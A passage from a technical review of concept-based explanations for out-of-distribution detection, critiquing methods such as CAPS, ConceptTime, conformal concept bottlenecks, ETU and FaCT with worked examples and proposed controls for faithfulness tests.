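Random directions would be a weak control for CAPS. In a space of 384 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at a right angle to most other vectors, with a typical cosine of about 0.05. The angle would therefore contribute little to the score, which would depend mainly on the size of the activation and the predicted class. If CAPS did no better than random directions, its concepts would be useless for detection, but doing better would show only that the direction has to be related to the class.

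Two other controls would be more demanding:

- **The classifier's own weights.** Replace the concept vector with the weights of the predicted class, scaled to length one. The score becomes an angle to those weights, adjusted for size, much like the one that Liu and Qin use.
- **The average activation of the class.** According to the SAE, this is roughly a fixed offset plus all the feature directions, each multiplied by its average activity. CAPS keeps the 20 most active and gives them equal weight, so its concept vector may be little more than a simplified class average.

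If either control matched CAPS, an engineer could get the same detection without an SAE, and the features' names would not explain the alarms. If CAPS clearly beat both, that would be the first real evidence that the choice of features matters. A further test could then compare features the clinician had named with equally active ones the clinician could not name.

CAPS has a higher AUROC than the largest logit on all three collections, by 9.8 points on retinal scans, 1.9 on tissue slides and 15.9 on endoscopy. The angle or the size of the activation therefore adds useful information, but these results don't show whether concepts add more than a class average would. The results for retinal scans and tissue slides also stayed largely stable when the number of concepts changed. This is convenient for engineers, but we would also expect it if any reasonable set of features gave roughly the same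 class direction.

Other detectors perturb features without using concepts. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yuan, Wang and Zhou, 2025) does almost the reverse of CAPS, perturbing features at right angles to the main directions of familiar data. Its method does not show that the concepts in CAPS are unnecessary.

### Active features and influential ones

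CAPS picks the features most active for a class, which may not be the ones that influence the classifier's answer. Chhetri and colleagues support this choice by citing *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), a study of language models, but its main finding is a reason for caution about the choice. Steering means amplifying a feature to change what a model writes. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but amplifying it had little effect until the strength was so high that the model only repeated "school". Another feature had the lowest possible score for matching its input, yet amplifying it produced coherent text about hair.

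Arad and colleagues found that few features score highly both for matching the input and for influencing the output. Removing features with little influence on the output made steering two to three times as effective. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer a model.

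The warning may apply less to CAPS, because CAPS uses the final layer and the influential features in the language models were mostly in later layers. But even there, filtering by influence helped. To check CAPS, an engineer could simply add each of the 20 directions separately and measure how much the logit changes.

### Which concept was missing?

Adding the directions separately would also recover information that CAPS discards. CAPS computes its score from the sum of 20 directions, so a large change means that the activation matches the sum poorly, but a user cannot tell which concept was missing.

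Suppose a class has only two concepts, "pyloric opening" with the direction (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and "bile" with the direction (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2. Their sum, scaled to unit length, is (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, and suppose the class weights equal this vector. An image that shows only the pyloric opening might have the activation (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0), and one that shows only bile might have (0, 0, 1.41, −1.41). Both activations are at 45 degrees to the sum, so the class logit changes by 0.5β for each image. The detector gives the two images the same score, although one lacks bile and the other lacks the pyloric opening.

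For small perturbations, the total change is simply the sum of the changes from the individual directions:

| Image | Part due to "pyloric opening" | Part due to "bile" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows only the pyloric opening | 0 | 0.5β | 0.5β |
| Shows only bile | 0.5β | 0 | 0.5β |

In this example the missing concept accounts for the whole change. With 20 overlapping directions the breakdown would be less clear, and some parts could be large for every image of the class, so a user would need the usual values for comparison. Chhetri and colleagues do not report such a breakdown, which would give the clinician a particular structure to look for and let researchers test whether restoring that structure's feature removes the alarm.

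## Distance to known patterns in sensor data

Image classifiers can look for features such as furry skin or a pyloric opening, but a pattern in an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity) or a motion sensor's output can last any length of time, and experts may have no name for it. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents ConceptTime, a classifier that learns recurring patterns from the signals themselves. ConceptTime then measures how far a new signal lies from all the patterns it has learned, whereas SAID and CAPS consider only those of the predicted class.

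### From forecasts to matches

ConceptTime works in seven steps:

1. **Forecast.** A network trained on unlabelled signals predicts the next value of each of $C$ channels. It gives a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, so it also states how sure it is.
2. **Measure surprise.** Compare each forecast with the value $x$ that actually came.
3. **Cut.** Divide the signal into $K$ segments, each 8 to 40 time steps long, placing the cuts where the total surprise is highest.
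4. **Summarize.** Describe each segment with $2C + 13$ statistics. They cover what the forecaster expected, how sure it was, what its errors looked like and when in the segment the surprise peaked.
5. **Cluster.** Group the training segments into 8, 16 or 32 clusters. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, which ConceptTime treats as a concept.
6. **Match.** Compute the distance from each new segment to every prototype and turn the distances into matches that add up to one.
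7. **Classify.** A small network predicts the class from the matches alone.

Only the last step trains on class labels. For a single channel, the surprise in step 2 is

$$\text{surprise} = \log \sigma + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

ConceptTime averages over channels when there are several. Suppose a single-channel forecast has a mean of 0 and the next value is 3. The surprise is 4.5 if the forecaster gave a variance of 1, but 1.6 if it gave a variance of 9. An error therefore counts for more when the forecaster was confident.

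Restricting the classifier to the matches can make it less accurate. ConceptTime was right 88.9% of the time on recordings of physical activity, compared with 97.3% for the best conventional method. But when detecting epileptic seizures in EEG, it was right 98.4% of the time, slightly more often than any conventional method tested.

### What the matches leave out

The matches come from applying softmax to the distances. If $d_{j,m}$ is the distance from segment $j$ to prototype $m$ and $\tau$ is a temperature, then

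$$\text{match}_{j,m} = \frac{e^{-d_{j,m}/\tau}}{\sum_{m'} e^{-d_{j,m'}/\tau}}, \qquad F(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{K\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \min_m d_{j,m}\right)$$

$F(x)$ is the fidelity score, which depends on each segment's distance to its nearest prototype. (This is a different use of "fidelity" from the faithfulness of an explanation.) Here are two signals with one segment each, two prototypes and a temperature of 1:

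| Distances to the prototypes | Match with the nearer one | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| (11, 13) | 0.88 | 0.00002 |

As with logits, softmax depends only on the differences between the distances. The classifier receives identical matches for the two signals, so it gives them the same answer with the same confidence. Its softmax confidence measures how strongly it favours one class, while the fidelity score measures whether the known patterns describe the signal.

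The score lies between 0 and 1, but it is not a probability. Abeywickrama and colleagues set $\tau$ to the median distance in the training data, so a signal whose segments all lie at that distance scores $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. A user who read this as "37% reliable" would distrust a typical signal.

Averaging over segments can also hide a brief fault. If nine segments lie at distance 1 and one at distance 11, the average is 2, the same as for a signal whose ten segments all lie at distance 2. Both signals score 0.14, although only one contains a very unusual segment.

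### Noise, shuffling and machine faults

Abeywickrama and colleagues report that the fidelity score reaches an AUROC of up to 99% on activity data where softmax confidence stays near chance. In their abstract, they claim only that it is competitive with other scores. Thirty people recorded the activity data with phones at their waists while walking, climbing stairs, sitting, standing or lying down. Clean recordings counted as familiar, and the OOD inputs were the same recordings with added noise or shuffled in time. The fidelity score's AUROC rose from 86.4% for the weakest noise to 99.2% for the strongest. Like softmax confidence, scores from two other methods that measure distances to learned patterns stayed near chance.

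The machine data come from healthy and damaged bearings under four operating conditions. Abeywickrama and colleagues trained on one condition and treated another as OOD, which gives 12 pairs. These are the averages:

| Score | AUROC | Familiar signals flagged when catching 95% of OOD signals |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 66.6% | 71.9% |
| Forecaster's average surprise | 53.3% | 77.0% |
| Softmax confidence | 52.8% | 93.5% |

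The fidelity score was the best of the six tested, but catching 95% of the OOD signals with it would mean flagging 72% of the familiar ones. Its AUROC also varied a lot between pairs, with a standard deviation of 18.7 points. It is fair to call this result "competitive", but describing it as "up to 99%" would mislead anyone who monitors machines.

Softmax confidence was at a disadvantage in both tests because ConceptTime's classifier never receives the absolute distances. A classifier that works on the raw signal might give a more useful confidence. *TS-OOD* (2025) applies eight general-purpose detectors, including the energy score, to time series, but Abeywickrama and colleagues compared ConceptTime with few of these. The machine results suggest that the prototypes add useful information to the forecaster's average surprise. The noisy activity recordings lack this comparison, and surprise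 alone might have worked well there because noise is hard to forecast.

All of these OOD signals belong to known classes under changed conditions. To test for new classes, *Hi-OSCAR* (2025) leaves an activity out of training. Its method did best when the missing activity was dragging, but a competing method did better when the missing activity was riding a tram. ConceptTime might do poorly on such a test because a new activity can consist of familiar movements, in which case each segment would lie close to some prototype.

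It is also unclear whether an alarm about a new operating condition is useful. Without retraining, a classifier trained on machine condition B was right 98.6% of the time on condition D, so most alarms there would reject correct answers. But one trained on condition A was right only 29.6% of the time on D. Abeywickrama and colleagues report detection only as an average over the 12 pairs, so we can't tell whether the fidelity score was lower where the classifier failed.

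Softmax confidence was much better than the fidelity score at catching errors on familiar EEG recordings. The error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds, was 0.14% for softmax confidence and 1.06% for the fidelity score. A seizure classifier can confuse two classes even when a signal is made entirely of known patterns, and the fidelity score does not measure that uncertainty. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that treating high fidelity as evidence of a correct answer could create false reassurance.

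### Deleting segments and changing features

Abeywickrama and colleagues also tested whether the segments closest to a prototype matter to the classifier. They deleted each signal's segments, closest first, and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve, where a lower area means the deleted segments mattered more. On EEG, the fidelity ranking had the lowest area, at 0.804. On the activity data, GradientSHAP, a standard attribution method, did slightly better, at 0.411 against 0.418. Both rankings beat a random order on both datasets.

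These tests replaced a deleted segment's matches with zeros, which never occur in real data. When Abeywickrama and colleagues repeated the EEG test using equal matches to every prototype instead of zeros, the areas were 0.751 for fidelity, 0.763 for GradientSHAP and 0.788 for a random order. The advantage over a random order is therefore real but small. It also applies to the classifier's answer and not to alarms, which depend on the segments far from every prototype. The fidelity ranking deletes those segments last.

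Another experiment changed the statistics used to describe each segment. On the same segments of the activity data, accuracy was 87.7% using the forecaster's predictions and their uncertainty, but 42.7% using the shape of the raw signal. The gap was smaller on EEG for sleep stages (74.4% against 59.0%) and smallest on EEG for seizures (96.4% against 94.6%).

Abeywickrama and colleagues conclude that the useful information is the deviation from the forecast, but the ablation does not support this for the activity data. Accuracy reached 87.7% using the average forecast, its average variance and the length of the segment, none of which measures how wrong the forecaster was. Adding the statistics that do measure its errors lowered accuracy to 85.7%. The average forecast for each channel probably follows the level of the signal, which may help distinguish standing from lying down because the phone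 is at a different angle.

### Reading a prototype

The fidelity score is based on an average distance with one term per segment, so software can identify the segment that lowered the score most. The clusters ignore correlations between statistics, so that segment's squared distance also splits into one term per statistic. We can therefore see exactly which statistics made the segment unusual, which was not possible with the ordinary Mahalanobis score.

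A nurse could hardly use those numbers, though, such as the correlation between successive forecast errors after each is divided by its expected size. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this semantic opacity, meaning that a person can follow the computation but its variables are not those an expert reasons with. In their example, an engineer thinks about overheating and thermal stress, while the model computes with hidden states. They argue that explaining the computation afterwards leaves the user to connect the hidden states to the engineer's concepts, with no guarantee that a connection exists.

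People name the prototypes by looking at the training segments closest to each one. With photographs, these examples usually share something visible. But ConceptTime can put two segments with different waveforms in the same cluster because the forecaster predicted both well. It can also separate two identical flat segments if one followed a quiet interval and the other a spike. To understand the grouping, a person would need to see the preceding signal and perhaps the forecast too.

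In one pair of EEG examples, five of the eight seizure segments fell in a region where the forecaster predicts poorly, and seven of the eight non-seizure segments fell where it predicts accurately. "Hard to forecast" would be an accurate label for the first region, but it describes the forecaster's performance rather than an event in the brain. If the label were "seizure pattern" instead, a clinician might not realize that a loose electrode could produce a similar signal. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that a prototype may reflect a sensor artifact as readily as a physiological event. They report no test of whether clinicians or engineers can interpret the prototypes.

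### Distance to a list of expected concepts

Distances are easier to read if the concepts have names from the start. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, train a network to predict annotated concepts in an image, then learn a list for each class of the concepts that should be present (1) or absent (0). The class whose list is closest becomes the answer. The distance is the sum of the mismatches:

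| Concept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected for the class | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted for the image | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mismatch | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The distance here is 1.4, and concept 7, which should be absent, contributes most to it. If concept 7 is "streaks" in a skin lesion, a dermatologist can look for streaks. This check requires training images with concept labels, which ConceptTime does not need.

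Zhang and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide how large a distance is too large. The method measures how far each labelled calibration example is from its true class and sets a limit that covers, for example, 95% of those distances. For a new input, it returns every class within that limit. If the calibration examples and new inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the returned set contains the true class at least 95% of the time.

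With a limit of 2.0 and distances of 1.4, 1.8 and 3.1 to three diagnoses, the dermatologist would see the two nearest. If all three distances exceeded 2.0, the set would be empty, which serves as an alarm. Zhang and colleagues aimed for 95% coverage on three collections:

| Images | Empty sets | True class included, non-empty sets | True class included, all images | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
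| 200 bird species | 53.3% | 95.0% | 44.4% | 1 |
| Skin lesions, 5 diagnoses | 0% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 3.4 |
| 10 kinds of object | 5.4% | 99.9% | 94.6% | 1 |

The column for all images is calculated from the previous two, on the assumption that the reported accuracy excludes empty sets. This must be true for the birds, because an empty set cannot contain the true class. The result is close to 95% for lesions and objects but far lower for birds. Zhang and colleagues note that accuracy on the bird test images was much lower than in training, so the calibration images may have been unrepresentative. The lesion sets nearly met the target by listing more than three of the five diagnoses on average, which gives a dermatologist little help.

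The guarantee also does not extend to unfamiliar inputs, because they break the exchangeability assumption. An empty set may still be a useful warning, but its detection rate needs the same testing as any other OOD score, and Zhang and colleagues tested only noise in the concept predictions. The guarantee does not cover the concepts either. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) aims to cover both labels and concepts while keeping them consistent with known rules.

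### Is ConceptTime immune to leakage?

Abeywickrama and colleagues say that their concepts are immune to leakage, which occurs when concept scores carry information beyond what their names convey. They argue that class labels cannot leak into the matches because the forecaster is trained and the clusters are formed without them. This is nearly true, but the researchers did use labelled validation data to choose the number of segments and the types of statistics.

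But concept scores can leak information even when the network that produces them is trained without the task labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to report whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using data that contained neither. A second network then used only these two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. Because the true answer to both concept questions was always "no", the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%. Even a small difference in the score for "is a 4", such as 0.02 rather than 0.01, carries information about the digit's shape.

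ConceptTime's classifier also receives graded scores. Suppose two segments match the prototype "calm rhythm" at 0.95 and 0.55. A user sees the same name for both, but the classifier can treat them differently. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the class that graded scores add to yes-or-no concepts. One could estimate this leakage for ConceptTime by giving the classifier only the name of each segment's nearest prototype and measuring how much accuracy falls. Abeywickrama and colleagues do not report such a test. In their appendix, they make the weaker and more defensible claim that ConceptTime avoids one possible source of leakage.

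*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary for accuracy when the named concepts are incomplete, as they usually are. In ConceptTime, leakage would mainly affect the explanation of the class. The fidelity score uses the distances directly, so its breakdown by segment stays exact even if the classifier uses information in the matches that their names don't convey.

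## Testing whether a concept explanation is faithful

ConceptTime's formula guarantees that its segments account for its fidelity score. Most concept explanations have no such guarantee. Detection completeness shows only that the concepts are sufficient, while concept agreement and the clinician's review show only that the names suit the images. To find out whether a stated reason drove a score, researchers have to change the reason and see whether the score changes with it. The meaning of the result depends on how they make the change and what they compare it with.

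### Deleting the stated reason

The simplest test is to remove whatever the explanation attributes the score to. Suppose an OOD detector accepts an endoscopy image with a score of 0.80, and the explanation attributes that score to the pyloric opening. A researcher paints a grey patch over the opening, and the score falls to 0.40. This looks like good evidence that the explanation is faithful, since covering something irrelevant should barely change the score.

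But the classifier was not trained on endoscopy images with grey patches, and an OOD detector is supposed to give unfamiliar images low scores, so the score might fall wherever the patch goes. If a patch of the same size over plain tissue lowers the score to 0.45, then 0.35 of the fall comes from the patch and 0.05 from losing the opening. The same problem affects deletion tests on ordinary classifiers, but it is worse here because the edit produces the unfamiliarity that the detector measures.

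Deleting a concept is a more convincing test when the deletion should raise the familiarity score. Suppose a detector flags a photograph of a skin lesion as unfamiliar, and the stated reason is "purple ink". Clumsy editing would usually lower the score, so if the score rises after someone removes the ink, the editing is unlikely to be the cause.

Many alarms are raised because something is missing. If the reason is "no pyloric opening", there is nothing to delete, so the researcher has to add a pyloric opening to the image, or increase the activation for that concept, and check that the alarm stops.

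### Retraining, imputation and regeneration

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) describes two earlier methods for handling the problem that deleting parts of an input makes it unfamiliar to the model. One, ROAR, retrains the model on the altered inputs so that they become familiar, but the retrained model is not the one that produced the original score. A detector retrained on images with grey patches would treat grey patches as normal, and it might also rely on different features.

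ROAD keeps the original model and fills the deleted region with plausible content, a step called imputation. It also addresses the problem that the region's shape can reveal the class, as when cutting a bird out of a photograph along its outline leaves a bird-shaped hole.

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev instead regenerate the whole input. Their method, ETU, tests detectors that look for crimes and accidents in surveillance footage. These detectors work on features that another network has computed from the video, so ETU changes the features and leaves the pixels alone:

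1. A network turns the features into a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, such as police officers, an arrest and a restrained suspect. It learned to do this from graphs written by a vision-language model.
2. ETU removes some nodes from the graph. The main test removes every chain that leads to an outcome.
3. A diffusion model adds noise to the original features and cleans them up again, using the reduced graph as a guide.
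4. The detector scores the result, along with a version regenerated from the complete graph. The difference between the two is the effect of the deletion.

Both versions in step 4 are regenerated, so comparing them largely cancels the effect of regeneration. In the main experiment, regenerating the features from the complete graph changed the AUROC of six detectors by at most 0.3 points, while removing the outcome chains lowered it by 4.2 to 6.8 points.

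As a control, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev removed the same number of nodes at random. This moved the features about as far but had almost no effect on the detectors. They also trained two other versions of ETU. The table gives the average loss of AUROC, in points, over the six detectors:

| Parts trained to make deletions stand out | Outcome chains removed | Random nodes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network only (ETU) | 5.76 | −0.17 |
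| Graph network and diffusion model | 15.18 | 17.66 |
| Neither | 1.15 | 0.60 |

In the version that also trains the diffusion model, the detectors lost 15 points rather than 6, but removing random nodes caused an even larger loss. The loss therefore came from distorted features, regardless of what ETU removed. Without the random control, the 15-point loss would have looked like much stronger evidence than the 6-point loss.

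The graph network in the successful version was trained to produce a very different summary when outcome chains are missing and nearly the same summary when background nodes are missing. Removing the background therefore has almost no effect by design, and D'Amicantonio and Bondarev say that this result does not describe the detector. When they dropped this training, outcome chains no longer mattered more than random nodes.

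They conclude that the training makes the deletion targeted. That seems right, but the deletion targets whatever the graph network came to associate with outcome chains, which may include more than the outcomes. They account for this by interpreting the effect as dependence on content linked to the graph rather than as the removal of a concept.

It is also unclear how well the chains reflect what happens in the videos. Three vision-language models' descriptions of the same videos mostly matched on the agents, actions and outcomes, but not on the links between them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the links from two models overlapped by 0.14 to 0.25 for the same video, compared with 0.11 to 0.17 for two different videos of the same type of crime. ETU also measures its effects over a whole dataset, so it cannot confirm the reason for a single alarm.

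### Transplanting concepts in a deepfake detector

Intervention tests change the supposed reason inside the model, or in its instructions, and observe the output. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev tried a simple one on Holmes-VAU, a vision-language model that gives a video an anomaly score and a written explanation. They showed it a video of a robbery and told it to ignore one of the people. The explanation changed, although it still mentioned that person. The score stayed nearly the same, so it evidently did not depend on what the explanation said.

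Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, carried out a more elaborate test on a network that classifies faces as real or fake. They learned 16 concepts from one of its later layers, each with one direction for reading the concept from an activation and another for writing it in. They then took pairs of images, a source and a target, and split each activation into a neutral base and a concept part. The test combines the base of the source with the concepts of the target:

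$$X_{\text{new}} = X_{\text{base, source}} + \sum_{i=1}^{16} u_{i,\text{target}}\; s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the writing direction of concept $i$ and $u_{i,\text{target}}$ is how strongly the target shows it. If the concepts drive the answer, the network should now give the target's answer. It did so 87.34% of the time.

How impressive the 87% score is depends on how Vanian and colleagues chose the image pairs, which they do not state. About 78% of their test images appear to be fake, judging by the concepts present in every image. If they drew the pairs at random and the classifier is mostly right, both images in a pair would get the same answer about 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²). A transplant that did nothing would therefore score about 66%, and one that always changed the answer to "fake" would score about 78%. But if every pair combined a real face with a fake one, a transplant that did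 nothing would score close to zero, and 87% would be excellent.

Vanian and colleagues also report no control with random directions. They found that about 25 dimensions account for over 90% of the variation in that layer, so replacing an activation's values along 16 directions may transfer much of the target's activation, whatever those directions represent. A fair control would replace the values along 16 random directions within those 25 dimensions. Another problem is that they chose to use 16 concepts partly because of the results on this same test.

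In a second experiment, they adjusted the concepts of misclassified images until the network gave the right answer, which worked 99.8% of the time. This shows that the concepts can control the answer, but it is weak evidence that they caused the original errors. In a two-class network, a large enough push in almost any direction that favours one class will change the answer.

Neither experiment tests whether the concept names are accurate, because both use only the directions. The concept called "fake-neck" is present in 97% of the real test images, about as often as in the fake ones. "Fake-forehead" overlaps far more with hair than with skin. Other concepts fit their names better, such as "fake-skin", which appears in 3% of real images but in 66% and 76% of those made with two of the four forgery techniques. A user who saw "fake-neck" highlighted on a genuine photograph would be misled,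 even if transplanting that concept had exactly the predicted effect.

One could run the same test on an OOD score by transplanting concepts and recomputing the score. But the new activation may be a mixture that no real image produces, and this alone could trigger an alarm. Transplanting concepts between two familiar images of the same class would show how much of the change in score comes from mixing.

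### FaCT and contributions that add up

Another option is to build the classifier so that the explanation is part of its computation. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, do this with two components. One is a type of network called B-cos, in which each unit computes

$$f(x) = \langle \hat w, x\rangle \,\bigl|\cos(\hat w, x)\bigr|^{B-1}$$

where $\hat w$ is the unit's weight vector, scaled to length one, and $B$ is a fixed number that controls how strongly the unit favours inputs that point in the same direction as its weights. For any given input the cosine is just a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the input's entries. The same holds for a whole stack of such layers, although the weights change from one input to the next.

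The other component is an SAE placed between two layers. The rest of the network receives only the activation that the SAE rebuilds, never the original, so every logit is exactly a sum of concept contributions:

$$\text{logit}_c = \sum_k \text{contribution}_{k,c}$$

In one example, the concept "yellow" provides 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". An engineer can also trace each concept back to the pixels in the same way. However, this method requires the engineer to replace the classifier instead of explaining the existing one. Accuracy on ImageNet was up to three percentage points lower than for the same B-cos networks without an SAE.

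Even when contributions sum exactly to the output, we cannot infer from them what would happen if a concept were absent. Suppose a single unit has $B = 2$, weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 4). The two vectors point the same way, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, with contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. If we set the second entry to zero, the cosine falls to 0.6 and the output to 1.08. This drop of 3.92 is larger than the second entry's contribution of 3.2 because removing that entry also reduces the effective weight on the first.

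Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also ran a deletion test. They removed concepts in order of contribution, then repeated the test using two standard measures of importance to set the order. The logit fell most steeply when they removed concepts by contribution, especially at earlier layers. One of the standard measures was at a disadvantage because it needs many trial deletions, and with so many concepts they had to use far fewer than usual.

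Part of the steep fall at early layers came from a few concepts that were active on every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts represent the average activation. Ranking concepts by contribution still worked best when these were protected from deletion. But a concept that contributes to every decision doesn't help a user understand a particular one, even if its contribution is measured accurately.

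Thirty-eight volunteers looked at the ten images that most activated each concept and rated how understandable the concept was from 1 to 5. They found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than individual channels of the original network. Highlighting the pixels responsible for the activation raised the ratings further, by about 0.5 points for early-layer concepts and by 2.5 points for a concept that responds to upward curves.

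These increases are probably somewhat too large. The volunteers were split into ten groups, so only about four people rated each version of a concept. One comparison also includes only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without highlighting, and some of those would have scored higher with different raters anyway. The low ratings still show that a concept can be faithful by construction without being interpretable. People could make little sense of these concepts from the images alone, even though the concepts' contributions add up as exactly as any others.

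FaCT explains each logit as a sum of concept contributions, and the same sums would also explain some uncertainty scores. The largest raw logit is already such a sum. Softmax confidence depends on the gaps between logits, and each gap is a difference between two sums. However, before computing the logits, FaCT discards whatever its SAE fails to reconstruct. If what makes an image unfamiliar is in the discarded part, it cannot affect any score based on those logits.

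### Random directions, untrained networks and repeated training

A concept method always produces concepts, whether or not they mean anything, so researchers need to compare them with a meaningless baseline. Random directions are the obvious choice. In an experiment by Olson and colleagues, SAE features matched far more of the categories people use than random directions did.

Simple alternatives are harder to beat than random highlighting. One is to treat the network's own channels as concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a second vision network to test whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. On their scale, where random highlighting scores zero, SAE features averaged 0.37 and channels 0.09.

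Another alternative is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main directions in which activations vary, without imposing sparsity. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared PCA with transcoders, close relatives of SAEs, on two language models. They removed the 32 features rated most important in an explanation and measured the normalized drop in the model's output, where a larger drop means a more faithful explanation. The test prompts were meant to provoke false answers and differed from the text used to train the transcoders.

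| Explanation | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original transcoder | 0.737 | 1.021 |
| PCA | 0.910 | 1.364 |
| Transcoder adapted to the new prompts | 0.963 | 1.693 |

PCA beat the original transcoder, but it had the advantage of using activations from the new prompts. With access to the same activations, the adapted transcoder did better than PCA. PCA also distorted the model's predictions more when its reconstructions replaced the real activations.

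Lim and colleagues also cite a 2025 report in which safety researchers at Google DeepMind found that SAE features did worse than dense alternatives on shifted data. According to the report's title, the team was giving SAE research a lower priority. FaCT's results are a partial reply, since its SAE features were more consistent than channels and easier for people to understand. But a feature that is easy to understand can still be a poor basis for predictions about unfamiliar data.

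Another control is to run the whole method on an untrained network, whose weights are still random. Such a network can respond differently to bright and dark images, or to smooth and striped ones, so an SAE may find features in it that people can name. If the explanations for the untrained network look as convincing as those for the trained one, they reflect the images or the method rather than anything the network has learned. Passing this test shows that an explanation depends on what the network learned, but not that the explanation is correct.

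Researchers should also train the SAE more than once. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared SAEs with different sparsity settings on the same layer, using a stability score that is 1 when two sets of features are identical. They got 0.76 for an early layer and 0.70 for a late one, and cite earlier work that found 0.5 for SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. (That work used other networks and data, so the figures are not directly comparable.)

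Scores at this level mean that retraining the SAE would replace or alter a good part of the vocabulary, which would change the reasons given for alarms. Retraining would also change the detector in SAID or CAPS, because their scores use the SAE.

### Leakage can make a test come out well

Concept leakage can inflate the results of both deletion and intervention tests. In the digit experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, copying the scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5" from one digit to another would often have changed the odd-or-even answer. This would have looked like evidence that the answer depended on the two named concepts, when the useful information was in small differences between scores that all meant "no".

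The deepfake experiment may have the same problem. It copies the exact strength of each concept at every position in the face, which could carry over much more than whether a "real nose" is present. A stricter version would copy only whether each concept is present and use the same typical strength for every image. If agreement then fell from 87% to, say, 70%, most of the effect would have come from information that the concept names don't convey.

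With labelled concepts, one can test for leakage more directly by training a small classifier on images that share the same concept labels. The classifier predicts each image's class from its concept scores. Identical labels cannot distinguish the classes, so if the classifier does better than guessing, the scores must contain other information about the class. Moderate leakage is not necessarily a reason to reject the model, since Espinosa Zarlenga argues that models with incomplete concepts need some leakage to be accurate. But it does mean that the named concepts only partly explain the model's answer.

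### Dictionaries that no longer fit

Even a sound test measures average faithfulness over the inputs used, which are often familiar. A detector's explanations matter most for the inputs it flags, and we have reason to expect them to be least faithful on those inputs.

Lim and colleagues explain geometrically why a concept explanation can miss part of an unfamiliar activation. An SAE or transcoder explains an activation using a dictionary, the set of directions stored in its decoder. Those directions suit the activations it was trained on. Suppose familiar activations lie along (1, 0) and the dictionary contains only that direction. If an unfamiliar input has the activation (0.8, 0.6), the dictionary can represent the 0.8 but not the 0.6, which accounts for 0.6², or 36%, of the squared length. An explanation based on the dictionary cannot include that part.

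To measure the mismatch, Lim and colleagues compare the main directions of the dictionary with those of the shifted activations:

$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{OOD}} - \Pi_{\text{dec}} \rVert_F$$

The matrix $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ projects an activation onto the dictionary's main directions, and $\Pi_{\text{OOD}}$ projects it onto the main directions of the shifted activations. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Lim and colleagues call $\Delta$ the faithfulness gap. They define the avoidable loss as how much more the dictionary misses than the best choice of equally many directions would, and prove that it lies between two multiples of $\Delta^2$. In the two-dimensional example, $\Delta^2$ is 0.72 and both multipliers are one half, so the avoidable loss is 0.36.

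This loss is closely related to the residual that ViM measures, the part of an activation outside the main directions of the training features. A dictionary trained on familiar data therefore cannot represent most of what makes ViM flag an input. The more unfamiliar an input looks by this measure, the less of it the concepts can explain.

In a small artificial network, the gap and the reconstruction error both grew as Lim and colleagues shifted the inputs further. To repair the dictionary, they rotate it onto the main directions of the new activations, then refit its directions so that they rebuild those activations well. The encoder does not change, so each input still activates the same features to the same degree. These are the results for GPT-2 on the prompts that provoke false answers:

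| Dictionary | Faithfulness gap | Fall after removing 32 features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated and refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

The rotation alone closed the gap completely but made the explanations worse on the deletion test. "Faithfulness gap" is therefore a misleading name. The gap measures whether the dictionary covers the right region of the activation space, not whether each feature points in the right direction within it. With both steps, the method matched or beat most alternatives that needed far more computation, including retraining on the new data.

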